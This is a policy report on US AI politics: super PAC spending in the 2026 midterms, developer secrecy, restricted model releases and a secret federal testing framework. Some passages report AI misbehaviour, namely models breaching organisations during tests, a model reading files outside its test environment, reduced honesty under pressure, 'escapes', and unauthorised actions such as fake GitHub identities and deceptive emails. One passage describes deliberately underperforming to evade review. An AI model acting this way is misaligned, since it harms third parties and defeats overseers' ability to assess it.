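| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money | None | In force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year ban on rules for model development | Disclosure, audits, no retaliation against whistleblowers | Sponsors moved its frontier rules into a separate bill |
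| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties in three areas | Disclosure, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | No vote |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws give way | The same, plus disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models | Full text unpublished |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. A federal law that set only minimum standards would leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place, since companies would still have to follow any stricter state laws. The industry could therefore get a national standard without the relief from state laws that it sought.

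### How super PACs work

Besides lobbying officials, companies can try to influence who gets elected. They may not donate to federal candidates directly, but they can give to a super PAC, a political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertisements for or against candidates. A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its advertising with a campaign.

A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and say which candidate each advertisement supports or opposes. The public can therefore learn which side it took, information that lobbying reports often omit. But the filings do not record what donors hoped to get, and an affiliated non-profit can often pay for "issue ads" without naming its donors.

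### The donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Leading the Future has an affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), another for Republicans (American Mission), and a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors. The group says it wants Congress, rather than the states, to lead on AI rules.

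*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group says its network raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The larger figure may include pledges and money that went to the other arms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. These gifts total $50 million, so four people may have supplied nearly all the money in that filing. OpenAI itself is not among the reported donors.

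Meta, by contrast, used company money. In 2025 it set up one super PAC for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. Both were meant to support candidates for state office. States were writing the laws that Meta most wanted to influence.

On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's $40 million was about seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The company may sincerely want stricter laws, but it already publishes much of what SB 53 requires, so such laws might cost it less than they would cost some rivals.

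### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress on 23 June 2026. The district is so safely Democratic that winning the primary effectively meant winning the seat. Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by then, and he warned that its attack on him would deter other legislators from regulating AI.

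The group's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities, and for taking donations from its employees. Bores said he had left Palantir over its work for those authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded the company (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). A voter who saw only these advertisements might not have learned that the dispute was about AI regulation.

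AI groups spent more than $27 million on the race, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future spent about $8 million, and groups supporting Bores spent the other $19 million or so, including $15 million from Public First. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, by about 39 per cent to 35.

Lasher would have been the favourite even without any AI money. He had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind him. Including Bloomberg's money, outside spending was roughly $18 million against Bores and $19 million for him. Some observers thought Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores by making him better known.

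The group did not clearly gain an ally either. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that after the race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported (85 per cent) won, with two races undecided at the time. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates (59 per cent) won.

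That comparison is nearly worthless, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. A group could have matched its record without spending anything by endorsing 48 likely winners. The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, as relayed by HR NEWS, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

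Individual races are more informative. The sums in the table are approximate, because news organisations counted different affiliates and periods.

| Candidate | Spending by AI groups | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darline Graham (Republican, South Carolina, Senate) | $4.1–4.8 million for her, from Leading the Future's network and a closely linked group | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (Republican, North Carolina) | Over $500,000 for her, from American Mission | Won primary, lost in November |
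| Aaron Flint (Republican, Montana) | Over $500,000 for him, from American Mission | Lost in November |
| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Over $300,000 for him in the primary, from Leading the Future | Won |
| Byron Donalds (Republican, Florida, governor) | Over $2 million for him, from Leading the Future | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) | Over $1.6 million for her in the primary, from a Public First committee | Won |
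| Scott Wiener (Democrat, California) | $3 million to a committee supporting him, from Public First | Won |

Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills, will join the House with Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, whom Public First also supported. But Public First backed several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News.

The national swing to the Democrats explains some of these results better than AI money does. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Graham lost a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and that Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio. Public opinion had also turned against the industry. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cited an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll combined AI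 with data centres, so some voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

### Did the money buy policy?

Even where a group's candidate won, the victory may not have changed policy. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent $2 million on him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main Democratic beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Winning candidates who agree with their donors often held the same views before they received support. Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his June primary, praising "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). He was already working on preemption, so the donation is poor evidence that money changed his position. Public First's support for Foushee raises the same problem. The group, which Anthropic funds, helped her win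 her primary three months before the Democratic commission she co-chairs rejected the June draft. The same standard for capture should apply to both cases.

The results of the 2026 elections can't explain Trump's order against state laws, because he signed it in December 2025. Donations are a more plausible route of influence, since Brockman and Altman are among Trump's biggest donors. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order nearly two months before OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. OpenAI's request makes its intent clear, and federal policy moved in the direction it wanted, but the evidence is weakest on whether the company caused the shift.

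Election results would also not show the effect Bores warned about. If a state legislator saw $8 million in attack ads and quietly dropped an AI bill, no FEC filing would record it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks intimidation was the purpose. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. The November results support Jacquez, but they came too late to affect the state legislative sessions of early 2026.

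Leading the Future may find it easier to block a federal law than to pass one. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. The group's allies could stop a federal law they considered too strict, but that would leave in force the state laws the campaign was meant to override.

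## What developers keep from governments and the public

The state laws that the industry wanted Congress to override are mostly disclosure laws. Where no such law applies, a developer decides what its staff may say and what to publish about how it built a model, whether it has a better one, and what has gone wrong. Officials who depend on a company for facts are easier to influence, but the secrecy is not in itself capture, because a company can keep most of these secrets without help from government. Developers often justify secrecy on safety grounds when it also protects their business.

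### How a model is built

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the number of parameters (175 billion) and listed the main collections of training data. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's exam scores but not its size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

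Safety is a better reason for withholding some of these details than others. A training method might help someone build a dangerous model, although they would also need a lot of computing power. The number of parameters alone would probably not help a criminal, but a rival could use it to estimate OpenAI's costs. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was unusually direct about the company's motives. He told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected that to change.

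OpenAI also said it planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against the scientific value of openness, though OpenAI would still have made the final decision.

Other developers now withhold much the same information. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, which California and the EU use in their thresholds, but only the developer knows the true figure.

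*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74 per cent a year earlier, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Six of the 13 developers, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models.

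The fall in the average probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made others harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points while publishing the same information as before. A few companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM scored 95, so a company can publish nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM's models are less capable than those of the frontier developers, so its disclosures are less useful to rivals and criminals. Energy use is a better test of the safety argument. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that disclose nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water their models require. These figures would not help anyone build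 a weapon, although a competitor might learn something about the size of a training run from its electricity use.

Developers publish far more about how their models behave than about how they build them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long and includes unflattering results, such as the finding that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Its short account of the training data describes "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. The card does not give model size or training compute.

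Outsiders often cannot check the published test results. Wan and colleagues found that companies gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests, and that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the answers gets an inflated score. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that an earlier Anthropic system card mentioned several tests the company said it had learned a lot from but did not give the results.

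### Training data under the EU's rules

In December 2025, four months after the AI Act began requiring public summaries of training data, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

Five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more developers had published summaries. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has since raised its count of summaries from 39 to 80 in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The timing suggests that the threat of fines worked better than the duty alone, though the lab may also have found summaries it had previously missed.

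Many public summaries of the training content of general-purpose AI models reveal little. The AI Accountability Lab grades them with a method set out by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The lab's assessment, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gave Anthropic's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary described only one dataset individually, Common Crawl, which is a public archive of web pages. It did not list the services from which Anthropic collected user data or the models that generated its synthetic data.

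The Commission is responsible for some of the vagueness, because its template asks for quantities in very broad bands. In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI followed the template by ticking "More than 1 million hours" for video. That band starts at about 114 years of video and has no upper limit.

### Restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would have helped attackers. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and several security companies, along with about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This let them find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers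 had a similar tool. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) had proposed using the time before a model's release this way.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, also lets individual security professionals who verify their identity use models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google limits its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted defenders too. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* warns business customers that the models they can buy are now, by design, less capable than the best ones.

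Anthropic later began to release one model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5*, its system card from June 2026, reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. By September, a business outside the vetted programmes could pay for some of the protection, because any Claude Enterprise customer could use a code-scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.1.

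Critics object that developers end up granting early access as a favour. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so before it chose them for Glasswing, and early access let them secure their products before smaller rivals could. But most other businesses depend on these companies' operating systems, browsers, chips and cloud services, so Anthropic would have included them even if it had considered only security.

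*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and how someone excluded can appeal. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was made for security or commercial reasons. Some security researchers with access told RUSI's researchers or others in the field that they did not fully understand what kind of access they had.

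RUSI argues that giving the American government early access may help a company win government contracts. It is more worried about governments pressing each developer separately to change whom it serves. In June 2026 American export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. RUSI uses "capture" to describe government pressure on companies, which is almost the opposite of how Carpenter and Moss use the word.

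Restricting a model costs a company sales, which is some evidence that the company takes the danger seriously. The restriction is also good publicity, since customers may want a product more if they hear that it is too powerful to sell. Anthropic could have had both effects in mind. OpenAI attracted the same suspicion in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of disinformation.

### Undisclosed models

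An undisclosed model is a finished model that a company uses internally without having announced it. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 such models were "about two months ahead of the public frontier". The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, does not explain how it reached this figure. Its one example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. Because OpenAI had already announced o3, this was a delayed release and not an undisclosed model.

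In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the research group Redwood Research, Buck guessed that working inside a frontier developer was as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His estimate is close to the institute's, but it covers everything that helps a safety researcher, including training methods and office politics, not only model capabilities. He said that employees he had asked gave similar answers, but he had not conducted a proper survey.

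The lead has varied widely. Buck says OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its main training run and kept the work behind its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. He thinks competition has since forced companies to release models faster, but he expects the lead to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

Some delay before a new model's release is useful to the public, because the company needs time to train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it and make it cheaper to run. But if the model speeds up the company's research, the company also has a reason to keep it from competitors. AI Frontiers gives the example of a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and reserved for its engineers.

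The America First Policy Institute worries that a foreign government could steal a model more capable than any that American officials have seen. The federal testing framework of June 2026 covers only models that developers plan to release, so a developer could keep using a more dangerous one internally. The institute proposes testing a model as soon as it matches its developer's best model, whether or not the developer plans to release it. A milder option is for developers to report regularly to federal agencies on the abilities of undisclosed models and the computing power devoted to them.

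The institute overstates the problem when it calls these models entirely unknown to the government. SB 53 requires large developers to send California confidential summaries of internal risks, every three months by default, and the state may share them with federal officials. However, a summary of risks provides much less information than access to the model would, and the requirement covers only developers above a revenue threshold. The institute mentions Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. The company has never released a model and has no product to sell, so it probably falls far below that threshold.

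### Incidents

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about how the company's researchers designed their models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives had concluded that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government and had not stolen customers' data. The breach became widely known only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

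Their conclusion may have been correct, but no outside authority had the chance to check it. SB 53 would probably not have changed this, because nobody was hurt.

Companies have disclosed more about incidents caused by their own models. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic revealed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as "low", up from "very low", citing recent incident disclosures. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 had read files outside its test environment during an external partner's tests, an incident it rated low in severity.

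A long gap between a breach and its disclosure may mean that the company was slow to detect the breach, or that it knew and delayed reporting it. Regulators need different remedies for poor monitoring and lack of candour, so the date of discovery matters as much as the date of the breach. However, the public often learns only the date of the announcement. European officials faced this difficulty when they questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes of summer 2026.

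### What employees may say

Employees know things that no published test would reveal, such as how managers react to evidence that a model is unsafe. Buck thinks their most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave well and how companies prevent misuse. Employees he knows through AI safety work usually tell him only what their employers would allow.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth more than all their other savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign.

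Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, that he was embarrassed by it and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to take the equity back, though he may not have read every clause. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

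OpenAI did not need this clause to protect safety or trade secrets, because employees had separate confidentiality duties. A former employee could have violated the clause just by calling the company careless. Anthropic had also included non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. If the complaint was right, the agreements kept information from the government as well as the public. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

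### What the companies asked the government to keep secret

Developers made few public requests for government secrecy, but some came in response to the White House's early 2025 call for proposals on a national AI plan. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked for classified communication channels between AI developers and intelligence agencies, and for faster security clearances for people in the industry. The stated purpose was to share intelligence about threats. For example, an agency that learned foreign spies were targeting a developer could warn the company without exposing its source.

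Such a channel could also keep important facts from the public. An employee who learned through it that spies had stolen a model could not legally tell a journalist or most members of Congress, and the company could not announce the theft without permission. But Anthropic did not ask the government to classify the company's own test results, and a few months later it published a proposal for a law requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. Its aims of secrecy for intelligence and more openness about safety are compatible as long as officials do not classify the safety findings too.

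In its submission that month, OpenAI also asked for classified intelligence about threats and proposed that the government work with companies on special models trained on classified data. The proposal would give OpenAI secret work and probably well-paid contracts, but OpenAI was not asking to hide information about the models it sells to everyone else.

Google came closest to asking for an exemption from disclosure. According to TechCrunch, Google urged the American government to oppose foreign transparency rules that the company considered too broad, including those then under discussion in the EU. It objected to rules that would expose trade secrets, let competitors copy its products or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. The last is a real danger if developers must disclose details of the safeguards, but the concern hardly applies to a list of training data.

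None of these requests was for the government to classify information about a company's own models. Google clearly intended its request to limit what the public learns, but the request is hard to connect to any policy change. Trump had revoked the federal duty to report on large training runs two months earlier, and the EU later required public summaries of training data despite the industry's objections.

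## The unpublished federal framework for testing frontier models

Developers publicly asked for little government secrecy in 2025, but they have worked under considerable secrecy since June 2026. That month, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary process for testing the most capable AI models before release. Officials classified the tests, declined to publish the rest of the rules, and told the government's main AI testing centre to stop issuing reports. A group of companies has seen the unpublished rules, which the White House concedes are unclassified.

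### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026) on 2 June. It gave several departments 60 days to set up secret tests and a framework for using them.

The tests are "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials must also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order does not otherwise define the term, so a developer cannot tell from the public text whether its model qualifies. Because the tests measure cyber capabilities, a model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking might not count.

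The departments had to design the framework "with AI developers". It would let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

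Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the last month before public release. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

The order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so developers may decline to take part, and it is much weaker than the licence Altman requested in 2023. But this disclaimer applies only to the order. The government kept its existing powers under other laws, including export controls, and used them against a developer ten days later.

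IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier, unsigned draft had asked for models 90 days ahead. The final version cut that period by two-thirds, which benefits developers by shortening their wait. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation. His own views could explain the cut, although companies may have requested it.

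### The halt to CAISI's reports

The Commerce Department already had a civilian body that tested models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or no safeguards, so its staff could see what a model could do if someone bypassed those protections. CAISI published some of its findings, and NIST, the standards institute that houses it, lists an April evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

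In early June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new order, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal (report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). They said Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The White House had also made CAISI take down a May announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

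Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for model evaluations to give more weight to security. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over the evaluations, and resented it because they thought CAISI was already doing the work the order assigned to a new group. If they were right about the motive, the secrecy came partly from a contest between government offices.

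OpenAI supported CAISI and had talked to officials about the centre's importance and about preserving its power. This fell short of asking for published reports, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer CAISI. It had worked with the centre since the Biden administration, while security agencies might judge a model too risky and delay its release. Still, if OpenAI had wanted secrecy above all, it would have had little reason to defend the one federal body that published test results.

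Some Republicans also objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish again. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced the letter on 30 June. Budd's argument was partly about competition with China, since CAISI's public reports had compared Chinese models with American ones and described their security flaws, which ordinary businesses could not learn about from classified reports.

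### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and it suspended both models worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government records, says that officials had never used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. The first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were "trusted partners" chosen by government agencies, which did not publish the partners' names or the selection criteria. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

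Accounts differ on why the government acted. In one, the models' safeguards had failed. In the other, the dispute was about a refusal to give access to models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, which fits the first account better. The second is harder to reconcile with Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline. But another agency might have wanted the access CAISI already had, or officials might have wanted access to something else.

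If the government acted because a safeguard failed, this was an ordinary, if abrupt, safety measure. If it acted over access, companies had good reason to doubt that the new framework was voluntary, whatever the order said. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) suspects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers went along with the informal process that summer because resisting would have been worse for them.

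CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer describes "a war of influence" among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. It does not name the business leaders or say what they wanted. If one was a rival of Anthropic who urged the government to act, that would be strong evidence of an attempt to use regulation against a competitor, but if they were customers who wanted the models back, it would suggest almost the opposite.

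### GPT-5.6

Within two weeks, in late June, OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted, according to Protect Democracy. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Other accounts support it. De Mooy describes a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6, and Transformer says the administration delayed the model and then approved it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

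Developers had previously chosen to restrict models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The government asked for the restriction on GPT-5.6, having just shown what it could do to a company's best models. OpenAI accepted a fairly short delay, but its agreement does not show that it wanted the terms.

Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that July. By the time officials finished the framework, they were already testing models by private arrangement with at least three developers.

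### What the companies saw in August

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official would not describe it, and said that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies went to the White House the next day to discuss it.

Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" at the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but quotes a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from these conversations. All three accounts could be right if some of the smaller companies attended only part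 of the day, or if they were small only in comparison with companies like Microsoft.

It is also unclear how much the companies could still change. The White House had called the framework finished, while Forlini's sources described a draft under review. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The order required officials to design the framework with developers, so company influence on it would be neither surprising nor improper. But without the drafts, outsiders cannot compare what the companies requested with what they got, the way journalists did for the EU's AI Act.

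Reports based on unnamed sources give a rough idea of the contents:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national-security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either condition.
- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release, not an early version.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
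- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

The last item might restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, but only after the company submits it, which gives the company a reason to submit late.

The framework may be broader than the order, because "national-security risks" could include help with biological weapons as well as hacking. It may also be narrower in practice if developers and officials disagree about what counts as state of the art.

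### The apparent omission of open-weight models

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. According to Nolan, some people expect this to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they will face fewer obstacles. Others expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", which would hurt developers of open ones. Even companies that work with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit one.

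The first prediction is sounder on timing, because a developer that skips the review can release a model up to 30 days earlier, which is valuable in a market where new models appear every few weeks. The second depends on whether buyers treat a review as a mark of quality. CBS News points out that the government does not have to publish the result and a company does not have to say whether it took part. A cautious bank might still ask its supplier whether the government had seen a model. OpenAI could say yes for its Astra model, which Altman told Axios the company had submitted. He called the process "productive".

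The two effects could also influence different customers. Start-ups and researchers would probably care more about price and early release, while government contractors and hospitals might care more about official review.

The framework exempts open-weight models, which one would not expect if the large closed developers had written it to burden their rivals. Practical reasons explain the exemption more easily. Nobody can recall a model's parameters once a developer has published them, and the best-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA.

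These Chinese models are also among those that most worry US officials. CAISI can test them after release, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it has not published such results since June.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. A detailed account of how the NSA measures hacking ability could show adversaries which attacks the agency expects and which it can stop. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape the review. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's main use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities for attack and defence, "something you'd want to keep private anyway". The column also suggests that officials have little to hide so far, because companies know much more about AI safety than the government.

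Neither point is a good reason to withhold the procedure. Rules about when to submit a model or how to appeal a decision do not reveal how to break into a power station. If the framework has almost nothing in it, publishing it would do little harm, though it might embarrass officials who had claimed to be vetting dangerous technology.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and offers a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as those for encryption key length and computer chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

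If the thresholds are published, however, a developer could build a model to fall just below them, as Nvidia did when it designed its H20 chip around US export limits. This is probably harder to do with a model's hacking ability than with chip performance, because hacking ability is hard to predict before training ends. Officials would still have to weigh some evasion against the benefit of rules that everyone can read.

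A government can publish results without giving away its tests, as Britain has done. Its AI Security Institute announced that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Other developers could use these results to check their own models for the same behaviour. The institute had switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access, so the numbers do not measure how often customers would encounter this behaviour.

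Secrecy also makes it harder for Congress to do its job. In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse created under the same order, through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. Its short press release did not name the participants or give the programme's terms. The legal protection for companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September, and an administration official said that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Legislators therefore had to consider renewing the protection for a programme whose terms, according to Protect Democracy, they had not seen. The need to keep software flaws secret until they are fixed is not a reason to withhold the programme's legal basis.

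### The September letter

In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology asked Trump to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

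The signatories were an unusual mix of groups on the left, including Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, and groups that generally oppose regulation, including Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They disliked the secrecy for different reasons. R Street's Adam Thierer had already called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation wants firmer federal rules. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, it compared AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

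The letter warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. The signatories did not say that any company had asked for the secrecy.

### The records request

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On 7 August it wrote to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the complete text, the participants' names, and the terms and legal authority for the review, but not the classified tests or thresholds.

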